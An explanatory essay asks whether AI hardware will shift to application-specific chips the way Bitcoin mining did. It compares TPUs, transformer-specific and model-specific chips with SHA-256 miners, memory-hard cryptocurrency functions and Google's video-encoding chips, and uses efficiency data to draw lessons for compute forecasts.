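# Will AI Move to Application-Specific Chips? The Bitcoin Comparison and Its Bearing on Compute Forecasts

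## What is the question, and what is an application-specific chip?

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one use. It leaves out the circuits its task doesn't need, so it does the job faster and with less electricity than a general-purpose processor. Bitcoin mining is the standard example. Mining means running one mathematical function, SHA-256, over and over, and within a few years miners had replaced ordinary processors with chips that compute only SHA-256. AI also requires huge amounts of repetitive arithmetic, but most of it still runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run many kinds of program. If AI made a similar switch, compute forecasts that extrapolate from the steady improvement of GPUs could be far too low.

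Lennart Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, raised the question while working on such forecasts. The AI market was big enough to pay for special chips, he wrote, and the growth in AI computing was about as old as Bitcoin, but "the ASICs" of AI had not appeared. His explanation was that every Bitcoin miner executes the same block of operations, whereas there is "not the one AI function". (He named the Bitcoin function as SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256. The slip does no harm to the argument, since either one is a single function that never changes.)

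He then left the door open. Neural networks might converge on certain basic building blocks, and the industry might build chips for one specific kind of network, in which case he expected "orders of magnitude" of progress, meaning at least one factor of ten and probably more. This was not a prediction that it would happen. AI might be too general, he wrote, and he had not worked through the feasibility. Heim's appendix to the series lists "Why haven't we seen ASICs for AI systems yet?" among its open research questions, together with whether someone could design hardware that runs transformers much faster. (A transformer is the neural network design, introduced in 2017, behind today's large language models.)

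Heim took from Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth the idea that computing is splitting into a fast lane, where demand is large enough and the workload specific enough to justify special chips, and a slow lane for everything else. He said we should assume AI is in the fast lane, which is in some tension with his view that AI did not have its special chips. Whether the two claims contradict each other depends on how specialized a chip has to be to count as special, and judging that requires knowing what these chips do.

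### What an AI chip spends its time on

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, with instructions for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights and inference uses them. For example, a network with a single weight could estimate a flat's rent from its floor area. Training adjusts the weight until the estimates match recorded rents, and inference multiplies a new flat's area by the finished weight. Heim writes in the first part of the series that a trained network is static and only lacks an input. This matters for chip design because nobody can build weights into silicon while training is still changing them.

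Inference with a language model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The two phases place very different demands on a chip because of how they use memory.

Most of the arithmetic in both is matrix multiplication. For example, if the inputs are 5 and 6 and the weights form a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the outputs are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. None of the four multiplications depends on another, so a chip with four multipliers can do them all at once. Real models use grids thousands of numbers wide, so chips with thousands of multipliers suit them.

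The multipliers, however, work on numbers that must come from memory, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which those numbers arrive, in bytes per second. sgopaluni's *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing* uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a running example. Its 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and during decode the machine must read essentially all of them for every new token. If the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second (a round number for illustration), one pass through the weights takes 35 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 28 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token, at roughly two operations per weight, is 140 billion floating-point operations (FLOP), which a processor that performs a thousand trillion FLOP a second could finish in 0.14 milliseconds. The multipliers would be idle more than 99% of the time, and replacing them with better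 ones would change almost nothing. Serving many users together helps a good deal because they can share one read of the weights. Prefill has the same advantage because it processes many tokens per read.

Another way to shorten the wait is to use fewer bits for each number. A number format sets how many bits represent each number and how the chip interprets them. At 4 bits each, the same 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, so a pass through them takes under 9 milliseconds. But a 4-bit format is coarse, with only 16 distinct values. Smaller formats also need less circuitry, and Heim noted that engineers could already convert trained networks from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers without much loss of accuracy. A chip can also mix formats, as Google's AI chips do when they multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits.

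### From general-purpose processor to fixed-function chip

Engineers often place chips on a spectrum from flexible to efficient. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is at the flexible end, since the same chip can run a word processor, control a rocket engine or classify images. Its weakness, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, is that it loads values from memory and stores the result back for every calculation, and memory is slow compared with the computing.

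A GPU packs thousands of arithmetic units into one processor. It is slower than a CPU on work that must be done one step at a time, but much faster when the steps are independent, as in the small grid above. According to Google Cloud, a typical training job runs about ten times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. But because a GPU has to support many kinds of software, each of its units keeps fetching operands from nearby storage and writing intermediate results back.

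The next chip on the usual diagram is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is full of generic logic blocks that the buyer wires together, and can rewire, after manufacture. Its place on the line is a little awkward because it can imitate almost any digital circuit, but configuring it is closer to designing hardware than to writing software. Comparing FPGAs with ASICs gives an unusually clean measurement of what a chip loses by being flexible. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, implemented the same set of test circuits on a commercial FPGA and as ASICs, both at the 90-nanometre generation of manufacturing. For circuits made only of basic logic, the FPGA needed on average 35 times the silicon area. Across the tests, it was three to four times slower and drew about 14 times the dynamic power, which is the power used to switch transistors.

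Kuon and Rose's less famous result is more relevant to AI. FPGA makers also put some fixed blocks on their chips, such as multipliers and memories. When the test circuits could use these, the area gap fell from 35 times to 18, and Kuon and Rose estimated that heavy use of such blocks could bring it below five. So a flexible chip can recover much of the advantage of a specialised one by using fixed circuits for just the parts that everybody uses. GPU designers have done something similar by adding matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. The ratios themselves come from FPGAs of twenty years ago and don't directly measure the gap between a GPU and the best specialised chip that could replace it.

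Fixed-function chips, such as Bitcoin miners, are at the efficient end and perform one computation that the maker has permanently fixed. Even at this end, the word ASIC covers a range of designs. Earlier studies cited by Kuon and Rose found that full-custom designs ran three to eight times faster than comparable ASICs built from standard cells, the library components that most designers use.

Efficiency figures for more specialized chips are easy to misread because they depend heavily on which chip they use as the baseline. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University think tank, put AI chips at tens to thousands of times the efficiency of CPUs. But CSET counts GPUs as AI chips, so some of that gain came years ago, when AI developers switched to GPUs, and cannot be repeated.

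Two things keep people from moving every task to application-specific chips. The first is the risk of guessing wrong about what the chip will need to do. Doug Burger of Microsoft, presenting an FPGA-based AI system in 2017, pointed out that companies building fixed AI chips must choose their operations and number formats at design time. If researchers then move to a format the chip lacks, its owner cannot add it. The second is non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), the one-time expense of designing a chip and preparing it for manufacture. For example, an NRE of $100 million would add $10,000 to each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $100 to each in a run of a million. FPGA buyers avoid most of this expense because the manufacturer spreads it over many customers.

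### Three degrees of specialisation

For neural networks, "application-specific" can mean at least three quite different things.

The least specialized of these chips is the programmable AI accelerator, which is designed for neural networks in general and still runs software. The best known is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Its core is a grid of multipliers, 128 by 128 in older versions and 256 by 256 in recent ones, wired so that each passes its result straight to its neighbour. According to Google Cloud, the grid needs no access to memory during a matrix multiplication, which removes the constant fetching that slows a GPU. A compiler translates the user's program into TPU instructions, so the same chip can run both language models and recommendation systems. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* advises against using TPUs for programs that branch frequently, for high-precision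 arithmetic, and for networks with custom operations in the main training loop. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* recounts that in 2018 the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson used the term "domain-specific architectures", which suits such chips better than ASIC, and took the first TPU as their worked example.

An architecture-specific chip goes further and runs only one family of networks, though with any weights. The start-up Etched announced one, Sohu, in 2024. Etched says Sohu runs transformers but cannot run convolutional or recurrent networks, two older designs, or the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements. According to Why You Should Join, a promotional newsletter, the chip can run transformers of different sizes and with different attention mechanisms (the part that relates tokens to one another), but cannot train them.

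A model-specific chip has the weights of one trained model built into its circuits. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) describes one, made by the start-up Taalas, that runs only one small Meta model. The only changes users can make are to adjust how much text the model takes in at once and to load low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour.

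| Kind of chip | What the maker fixes | What the user can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Many parallel arithmetic units | Almost any parallel program | Nvidia H100 |
| Programmable AI accelerator | A layout centred on matrix multiplication | The network, its weights and the program | Google TPU |
| Architecture-specific chip | One family of networks | Weights, model size, some design details | Etched Sohu |
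| Model-specific chip | One network and its weights | Text length, small add-on weights | Taalas HC1 |
| Bitcoin miner | The function SHA-256 | Only the input data | Any current mining chip |

The model-specific chip is the most similar to a Bitcoin miner of the chips in this table. It is a riskier investment than a miner in one respect, because AI companies keep replacing their models while SHA-256 stays the same.

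### Has AI moved to ASICs already?

AI already uses application-specific chips on a large scale, if TPUs count. Google calls TPUs application-specific integrated circuits, and the trade press uses the term freely. The headline of Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, applies it to OpenAI's first chip. The term is broad enough to cover these chips, and TechTarget applies it to everything from the chip in an office coffee maker to AI accelerators. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) reports estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Google supplied 25.4% of the AI computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June, and that Amazon, which also designs its own accelerators, supplied 4.6%. Their combined share was 30%, compared with 62.5% for Nvidia, though Epoch flags significant uncertainty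 in the data.

In 2021, Heim did not think TPUs settled whether AI would move to application-specific chips. He called both GPUs and TPUs "still fairly general" in what they can compute, though he also cited the TPU as a step from the GPU towards the ASIC. Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, makes a similar distinction. In Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA*, he describes Nvidia's and Google's accelerators as flexible and his own as able to run only a "very narrow class of model". He has a product to sell, but the distinction is sound. By this standard, Epoch's shipment estimates show hardly any move to application-specific chips, since the five companies they cover mainly sell chips that run many kinds of network.

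Much confusion comes from mixing up the two standards. Hashrate Index's *AI ASICs Explained*, written for Bitcoin miners, says that the thesis behind their industry, that purpose-built silicon beats general-purpose computing, is "now reshaping AI infrastructure". But "ASIC" can mean a chip that computes one function or a chip that runs compiled software, and the gains of the first do not carry over to the second. Forecasts can be misread in the same way. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* reports that analysts at Omdia expect custom chips to outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028, which could happen without anyone selling an architecture-specific chip.

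Even Google's talk of specialisation fits this pattern. Its chip chief, Amin Vahdat, says in The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* that "the future is going to be about specialisation", and the company now has four TPU variants. The two newest are reconfigurations of existing designs, one for confidential computing and one for requests with very long inputs. Both are specialised for a kind of job, but the customer still chooses which network to run. Heim's orders of magnitude were for something narrower, a chip built for one "specific AI system's architecture", so the number of TPU variants cannot show whether he was right.

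## Why did Bitcoin mining move to fixed-function chips?

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank behind it. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the same ledger of payments, and miners add batches of payments, called blocks, to the ledger. Whoever adds a block earns new bitcoins. To add one, a miner has to find a number that passes a certain test, and the only practical method is to try numbers until one passes. The details of this test are the main reason mining hardware changed as it did.

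### What a miner computes

The test starts from a block header, an 80-byte string that summarises the proposed block. *AsicBoost A Speedup for Bitcoin Mining* (Hanke, 2016) lists the header's fields. Four bytes give the version of the rules, 32 identify the previous block, 32 are a digest of the payments in the new block (the "Merkle root"), four give the time and four give the current difficulty. The last four bytes are the nonce, which the miner can set to any value.

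The miner runs the header through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit number, then runs the result through SHA-256 again. If the final output is below a threshold called the target, the miner wins and broadcasts the header. Otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Changing even one bit of the header gives an unrelated output, so a near miss doesn't help the miner choose the next attempt.

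A small target means the output must begin with many zeros. If the rule were four zero bits, one attempt in 16 would succeed. Bitcoin began in 2009 with about 32 zero bits, or one success in 4.3 billion attempts, and by October 2013 it required 60 zero bits, according to *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois, Grajek and Naik, 2013). ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the difficulty in the summer of 2026 at 126.23 trillion times the original. That works out to one success in about 5×10²³ attempts.

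SHA-256 reads its input in 64-byte chunks. It expands each chunk into 64 words of 32 bits, then mixes them into a running 256-bit state over 64 rounds, one word per round. Each round consists of 32-bit additions, rotations (moving a word's bits along by a set number of places) and bit-by-bit logic. The 80-byte header needs two chunks, with padding to fill the second.

The nonce is in the second chunk, so a miner can process the first chunk once and reuse the resulting state for every nonce. Each attempt then takes 64 rounds to finish the first hash, 64 more for the second hash, and one comparison with the target.

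### Why this suits silicon

A circuit that does this work needs to hold only the 256-bit state and the 512-bit chunk, a total of 96 bytes. These fit in registers beside the arithmetic circuits, so the chip needs no external memory. Hanke's mining loop takes in only 44 bytes, the saved state and the 12 header bytes before the nonce, and can then try all 4.3 billion nonces without further input. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) puts a double hash at a few thousand operations, so the chip performs hundreds of billions of operations per byte of input. By comparison, the language model in the previous section's Llama example performs about one operation per byte it reads when serving one user.

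The rounds of a single hash must run in order, because each uses the result of the one before. But separate attempts are independent, so designers can run many at once in a pipeline. They build a separate circuit for every round and connect the circuits in a row, like stations on an assembly line. At each clock tick, every attempt moves to the next circuit and a new attempt enters, so once the pipeline is full, one attempt finishes per tick. An early mining chip from the company ASICMiner worked this way and tried 330 million nonces a second.

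Because the sequence of operations never varies, a mining chip doesn't need to fetch instructions or predict branches. Rotating bits by a constant amount requires only wiring. Ordinary processors, as Taylor points out, have extra hardware for less regular programs, which slows mining and wastes energy.

Designers make a bigger miner mostly by copying the same hardware. Butterfly Labs put 16 pipelines on one chip, and the Antminer S9, made by the Chinese company Bitmain, contains 189 chips. The copies don't need to exchange data. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, a study of data centres built around ASICs, found that Bitcoin machines need no bandwidth between chips and little or no memory on each chip. But the machines use a great deal of power in a small area, so cooling is a serious design problem.

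### From CPU to ASIC

Miners used the CPUs of ordinary computers when Bitcoin started in January 2009. Taylor dates the first public GPU mining program to September 2010 and the first open-source FPGA miner to June 2011. The first fixed-function chips (ASICs) were running by January 2013, four years after Bitcoin started.

| Representative device | When miners began using this kind of hardware | Joules per billion hashes |
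|---|---|---|
| Two Intel i7-3930K CPUs | January 2009 | 2,385 |
| AMD 7970 GPU (28 nm) | September 2010 | 419 |
| Board with four Spartan-6 FPGAs | June 2011 | 45 |
| ASICMiner chip (130 nm) | January 2013 | 7.6 |
| BitFury chip (55 nm) | Mid-2013 | 0.8 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 (16 nm) | Mid-2015 | 0.098 |
| Bitmain Antminer S23 Hydro | January 2026 | 0.0095 |

The CPU and GPU figures come from Xie and colleagues, and the next four from Taylor's power and speed data. The last comes from ABC Money's *ASIC Miner Trends In The UK* (2026), which lists the water-cooled S23 at 580 trillion hashes a second and 5,510 watts. The rows are not perfectly comparable because some cover a chip and others a whole machine. For other models, Courtois and colleagues calculated 4,000 joules for CPUs and 210 for a GPU, so the first two rows could easily be off by a factor of two. That error would be small compared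 with the total improvement of about 250,000 times.

Miners used FPGAs only briefly. FPGAs used up to five times less energy than GPUs, but they cost more for the same speed because GPU makers sold in high volume and manufactured on newer processes. It took a year or two for the electricity savings to make up for the higher price, and by then ASICs had arrived.

The people who built the first Bitcoin ASICs were mostly enthusiasts. In June 2012, Butterfly Labs took orders for machines that it said would mine 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs, and it collected more than $250,000 on the first day. Three founders started ASICMiner the next month, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier, and raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. A third firm, Avalon, delivered its first machine to a customer on 30 January 2013, and the machine earned about 15 bitcoins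 that day. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) noted that hardware from these self-financed groups outperformed anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could supply by orders of magnitude.

### How much of the gain came from specialised design?

The gains in the table come partly from more specialised chips and partly from the move from 130 nm manufacturing to far finer processes, which would have made almost any chip more efficient. Only the gain from specialised design is relevant to Heim's question, because GPUs also benefit from better manufacturing.

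Comparing chips from the same process node removes most of the manufacturing effect. Xie and colleagues put a 28 nm GPU at 419 joules per billion hashes and a 28 nm ASIC server at 0.51, a gap of about 820 times. Their ASIC server was the best design found in a search over many, but the 28 nm miners that companies actually sold used around 0.7 joules, according to Taylor, which is still a gap of about 600 times. Taylor also found that ASICMiner's first chip was 40 times more energy-efficient than the AMD GPU, even though it was made on a process four generations older.

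What happened after that first jump is the subject of a study by two Princeton researchers, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*. They collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model what a chip's physical properties (its process node, area, clock speed and power budget) should allow it to do, whatever its task. They then divided the improvement in real chips by the improvement the model predicted. They call the result the chip specialization return:

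specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from physical improvements

For example, if a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors alone should have made it five times as fast, the design contributed a factor of two.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured how many hashes per second Bitcoin ASICs compute per square millimetre of chip. This rose by a factor of 510 between the first 130 nm chips and the 16 nm chips of 2016. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for only about 1.7.

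The figure of 1.7 understates how much specialisation mattered, because the comparison starts with a chip that already computed nothing but SHA-256. The total gain over an old AMD CPU was about 600,000 times. A factor of almost 600 came after the first ASIC, so the steps from CPU to first ASIC were worth roughly 1,000 times. Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that switching to a new kind of hardware gives a one-time boost, and that later gains come mainly from manufacturing. If AI repeated the pattern, computing power per dollar or per watt would jump once and then go back to growing about as fast as chip manufacturing improves.

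For a while, the gain in energy efficiency from better design even fell, because mining companies moved from 110 nm to 28 nm chips in 15 months, faster than they could refine their circuits. BitFury instead put its effort into a fully custom 55 nm chip, which used 0.8 joules per billion hashes, while the 28 nm machines from two competitors, HashFast and CoinTerra, used more than 1.1. Both competitors went out of business, and Taylor says BitFury's efficient chips were one of the causes.

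Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the same method to other kinds of chip:

- For GPUs running video games, frame rates rose 13 to 16 times between the 65 nm and 16 nm generations, but the return from design was only 1.0 to 1.6.
- For video-decoding ASICs, throughput rose by up to 64 times. The best performers had a return below one, so they made worse use of their transistors than the oldest chip in the sample.
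- For FPGAs running two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, throughput rose about 24 and 9 times, and the return from design reached as much as 6.

Neural networks were the exception, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed to the field being young. Researchers were still finding better algorithms, such as one that rearranges the arithmetic to use fewer multiplications. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the gains to level off as the field matured. In the fastest designs, the return had already stopped rising, and the extra speed came from using more of the FPGA.

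The evidence on neural networks is thin, though. It covers four years of FPGA work on two networks, from 2012 and 2014, and includes no ASICs or transformers. The method also defines the specialization return as whatever the physical model doesn't predict, so errors in the model count as good or bad design. For example, makers of specialized chips often don't publish transistor counts, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff had to estimate them from chip area and process node.

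Their forecast was also too low. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nm and projected that Bitcoin ASICs would then reach between 24.4 and 82.1 billion hashes per joule. The S23 Hydro uses 9.5 joules per trillion hashes, which is about 105 billion hashes per joule. Part of the explanation is that manufacturing moved past 5 nm. FutureBit (2026), a maker of home miners, now sells a machine with 3 nm chips. That machine uses 15 joules per trillion hashes in its economical mode, over 50% more than the S23 Hydro, so a newer process doesn't guarantee record efficiency. Efficiency gains have still slowed. Energy per hash fell almost 80 times between the first ASICMiner chip and the Antminer S9, which was on sale by 2017, but only about ten times from the S9 to the S23 Hydro.

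### How little room the algorithm left

Mining might also have improved through better mathematics rather than better circuits. In 2013, Courtois and colleagues expected someone to find a substantially better way of mining sooner or later, perhaps with quantum computers or algebraic attacks on SHA-256, though they called this a "super optimistic assumption". The best-known improvement since then, AsicBoost, gives a gain of about 20%.

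AsicBoost exploits the layout of the header to reuse work across attempts. Each attempt computes two hashes, and each hash expands a chunk and then mixes the resulting words into the state. These four steps take roughly equal amounts of computation. The first expansion depends only on the second chunk of the header, so a miner can do it once for several headers that differ only in the first chunk. Only the last four bytes of the Merkle root fall in the second chunk, so the miner can find such headers by generating many roots and keeping those whose last four bytes match.

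If the expansion is a fraction *x* of the work and *n* headers share it, the saving is *x*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With *x* at a quarter, sharing the expansion between two headers saves 12.5% and between five saves 20%, and the saving stays below 25% however many headers share it. Hanke co-invented the method and was seeking a patent on it, so he had reason to present it favourably, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff also give the gain as 20%. The earlier tricks combined had saved an estimated 7%.

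These numbers are small compared with the factor of several hundred from specialised hardware. *The accelerator wall* calls Bitcoin mining a "confined" computation, and according to a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, such tasks leave little to improve after a reasonable first design. This also made it safe to build mining into silicon, since nobody was likely to find a new algorithm that would make the chips obsolete.

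### Why miners had to switch

Even when a task suits an ASIC, people may not have to buy one. Bitcoin miners had much less choice because of how the system pays them.

The network issues a set number of bitcoins per block. In 2017 it was 12.5, and with a block about every ten minutes, the world's miners together earned 1,800 bitcoins a day plus fees. If better hardware makes blocks arrive too quickly, the software raises the difficulty to restore the ten-minute average. It adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. Faster machines therefore change each miner's share of the bitcoins without increasing the total.

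Suppose a miner does 1% of the world's hashing and earns 18 bitcoins a day. If everyone else buys machines that are twice as fast, this miner's share falls to about 0.5% and its income to about 9 bitcoins a day, but its electricity bill stays the same. ABC Money puts electricity at 60–80% of a miner's operating costs, so the machines that use the most energy per hash are the first to lose money.

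Taylor compares the income from mining with the energy cost of each kind of hardware, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the figures in the table above, a GPU that performs a billion hashes a second costs about $2 a day to power, and an FPGA about 22 cents. The same hashing on an Antminer S9 costs about a twentieth of a cent. As ASICs spread, the income per billion hashes fell below the running cost of GPUs, then of FPGAs, then of all but the latest ASICs, and owners unplugged the machines that no longer paid. (A rise in the price of bitcoin could delay this, and Taylor notes that running a chip at a lower voltage gave it a few extra months.)

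Delivery dates were extremely important because mining difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks. At that rate, a machine makes 57% of its lifetime earnings in its first three months and 81% in its first six. Butterfly Labs, whose chips drew four to eight times the expected power, took nearly a year to clear its backlog, and by then the customers at the back of the queue had lost most of what their machines could have earned.

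The race also depends on Bitcoin continuing to use SHA-256. The function is part of the software, and the participants could agree to change it. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky proposed a new mining function in May 2013, just as ASICs were spreading. Courtois and colleagues considered a change likely but warned that people who had invested heavily in ASICs might flatly reject it. Miners still use SHA-256 chips in 2026, and their investment in these chips helped to preserve the stable function that had made the chips worth buying. The designers of some other currencies instead chose functions intended to resist ASICs.

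Difficulty can also fall. ChinaTechNews reports that it dropped 19.9% from its November 2025 peak as mining became less profitable and operators shut down some of the world's mining machines. Several large mining companies are turning to AI data centres. They can reuse their power supply, but not their mining chips, which can't run a neural network.

Of the conditions below, the first six made the move to fixed-function chips possible, and the last two compelled it.

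1. All miners needed the same function, so one chip design could serve the whole market.
2. The function stayed the same for longer than it took to design a chip and earn back the cost, and the owners of the chips had every reason to keep it that way.
3. The complete computation fitted on the chip and needed almost no data from outside, so faster arithmetic meant faster mining, with no wait for memory.
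4. Attempts were independent, which let a designer perfect one small circuit and then copy it across many chips without connecting the copies.
5. Existing hardware was very inefficient at the task. With a gap of several hundred times at the same process node, even a rushed design on an old process could beat the best GPU.
6. The first chips were cheap to develop compared with what they could earn. Xie and colleagues note that a simple application like Bitcoin may need no licensed circuit designs beyond standard cells, and buyers had no large body of existing software that the chip had to support.
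7. Miners competed for a fixed total reward, so each purchase of better hardware reduced the income of everyone who hadn't bought it.
8. Electricity was such a large part of running costs that the owner of an inefficient machine soon paid more to run it than it earned.

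## What happened to other tasks that could have their own chips?

Bitcoin mining met all eight conditions, so on its own it can't show which mattered most. Other tasks met only some. The closest comparisons are the digital currencies whose designers tried to keep ASICs out.

### Tasks that need memory

Litecoin works much like Bitcoin but uses a function called Scrypt, which Colin Percival designed in 2009 to protect passwords. Someone who steals a file of scrambled passwords can recover them by guessing, and custom chips make guessing cheap. To counter this, Percival made each guess require a lot of memory. *HashCore* (2019), which proposes a mining function for ordinary processors, explains that memory costs about the same in a custom machine as in a general one, so the custom machine's advantage shrinks as memory makes up more of the hardware.

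In Litecoin's version, each attempt fills a 128-kilobyte scratchpad with 1,024 blocks of data. It then reads blocks back in an order that depends on the results so far, so a miner can't fetch them in advance. But 128 kilobytes is small enough to fit on a chip beside the arithmetic circuits. *Scrypt Mining with ASICs* (Watkins, 2022), a student design study using 2014 data, gives a read time of 0.75 nanoseconds for on-chip memory and about 60 nanoseconds for separate memory chips. A designer can give each small core its own scratchpad and copy the pair across the chip, much as in a Bitcoin miner.

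Estimates of the resulting gain over a GPU vary widely. Watkins's paper design was about 12 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. Ethereum's *EIP-1057*, a proposal for a rival mining function, puts the potential gain at around 1,000 times, the same as for Bitcoin. Computer architects who modelled complete mining data centres with 28 nm chips estimated gains of 155 times for Litecoin and 1,057 times for Bitcoin, measured by lifetime cost per hash. This last comparison is the most useful because it treats both currencies alike. It suggests that the scratchpad cut the gain by a factor of about seven. The remaining gain was still large, and ASICs took over Litecoin mining.

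Ethereum's designers used far more memory. Their function, Ethash, relies on a dataset of several gigabytes, too big for any chip's internal memory. Each attempt reads 128 bytes from an unpredictable place in this dataset, does a little arithmetic to choose the next place, and repeats this 64 times. That comes to 8,192 bytes per attempt, so

maximum attempts per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

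A GPU whose memory delivered 500 gigabytes a second could make at most 61 million Ethereum mining attempts a second, however fast its arithmetic was. *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) calls this limit an intentional bottleneck and credits it with keeping ASICs out of Ethereum mining until 2018, when Bitmain released one.

An Ethash chip can leave out most of a GPU's circuits, but it still needs the memory, and the Ethereum proposal estimates the gain at only about two times. For a later chip, the Jasminer X4, Tom's Hardware's *Fanless Ethereum Mining Box Looks Like a PS2* gives the maker's figures as 65 million hashes a second at about 23 watts for the chip, or 30 for the whole box. That is 2.2 to 2.8 million hashes per joule. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, collected over 500 benchmarks of mining hardware and put typical efficiency at 0.48 million hashes per joule by September 2022. The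 X4 was therefore 4.5 to 6 times as efficient as typical hardware, if it performed as advertised. Some Ethash machines fell short of their ratings. McDonald found that one miner's 300 or so Innosilicon ASICs ran at a median of 374 million hashes a second, a quarter below their rating.

The X4's advantage came mostly from its memory. A teardown in TechInsights' *China breaks through restrictions with advanced chiplet strategy* (2023) found that the maker had bonded the memory directly to the logic, which TechInsights called a first for the industry. This gave the chip up to a terabyte a second of bandwidth for very little power. Ethash is the mining function most similar to language-model decoding, which also spends most of its time waiting for memory. The best Ethash ASIC won by a single-digit factor.

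Because the gain was so small, ASICs never drove GPUs out. According to the proposal, they "may" have supplied as much as 40% of Ethereum's hashing, but it was arguing for a function that would shut them out. McDonald says mining stayed mainly on GPUs, and the names miners gave their machines in one large mining pool suggested a wide mix of models.

Buyers of Ethash ASICs also faced a deadline. Ethereum had long planned to stop mining, and it did so on 15 September 2022. A few months earlier, a discounted X4 box cost $1,449 and earned about $2.85 a day, so it would have taken over 500 days to pay for itself. After the switch, GPU owners could sell their cards to gamers, while an X4 could only mine the smaller currencies that still used the same function.

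### Functions that change

The developers of the cryptocurrency Monero decided to fight ASICs by changing its mining function. The original function, CryptoNight, needed a two-megabyte scratchpad for each attempt. That memory would take up most of an ASIC and limit its number of cores, but the Ethereum proposal still estimates a gain of about 50 times over general hardware. That made a chip worth building, and Bitmain announced one in March 2018.

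Monero's developers changed a few steps of CryptoNight that April. Owners of CPUs and GPUs installed a software update and kept mining. The ASICs could no longer mine Monero, though some smaller currencies kept the old function. The network's total hashing rate fell by more than half, which suggests that ASICs had been doing much of the mining before anyone advertised them.

The developers changed the function again in October 2018 and March 2019. By early 2019, miners had already found signs of new ASICs, so chip designers could apparently respond within months. To keep ASICs out this way, the developers would have had to keep changing the function faster than a manufacturer could design a chip and earn back its cost, and every change required everyone on the network to update their software.

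In November 2019, Monero moved to RandomX, which makes the changes automatic. Each mining attempt generates eight short random programs and runs them one after another. The programs mix integer arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and branches, and use about two gigabytes of data. A chip that handles all of this well needs most of what a CPU has. Bitmain released a RandomX machine in 2023, but its rated efficiency was close to that of a good desktop processor.

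HashCore takes the same idea further by modelling its random programs on SPEC CPU 2017, a set of benchmark programs that makers of desktop and server processors already optimise for. ProgPoW, the function in the Ethereum proposal, does something similar for GPUs by drawing a new random sequence of operations roughly every two minutes, so that only programmable hardware can keep up. A custom chip could drop the graphics circuits and the floating-point units and adjust a few instructions, for an estimated gain of 1.1 to 1.2 times. ProgPoW's own advocates made that estimate, and Ethereum never adopted the function, so no chip designer had a reason to test it. But the logic is sound, because the best chip for running arbitrary GPU programs is more or less a GPU.

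### Stable standards with large markets

Video encoding has a more stable function than most of these currencies and far more users. When someone uploads a video to YouTube, Google converts it into several sizes and compresses each one in formats such as H.264 and the newer VP9. Each format's published standard specifies the structure of a compressed file so that any player can read it, but doesn't specify how the encoder must produce it.

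*Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan et al., 2021) describes the video coding unit (VCU), a chip Google built to process video. Its designers chose what to put in silicon based on how much computing each part of the job needed and how settled it was. Encoding needed the most computing and was stable enough, so each chip has ten encoder cores. Decoding was the next priority. The software that decides how many bits to use for each frame was still improving, so the designers left it on ordinary processors.

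That decision let Google improve the VCU's compression after the chips were in service. At first, the VCU needed 11.5% more bits than software encoders to reach the same quality in H.264, and 18% more in VP9, partly because a fixed pipeline can't use every technique available to a CPU. Google's engineers kept tuning the bit-allocation software, and the hardware eventually caught up.

Ranganathan and colleagues compared a server holding 20 VCUs with a two-processor Intel server and with the same server carrying four Nvidia T4 GPUs. They measured throughput per dollar, counting the purchase price and three years of running costs:

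| System | H.264 throughput per dollar | VP9 throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| CPU server | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Server with four T4 GPUs | 1.5 | Not supported |
| Server with 20 VCUs | 7.0 | 33.3 |

According to Google's slides for the Hot Chips conference, a single VCU matches one CPU server on H.264 and five on VP9.

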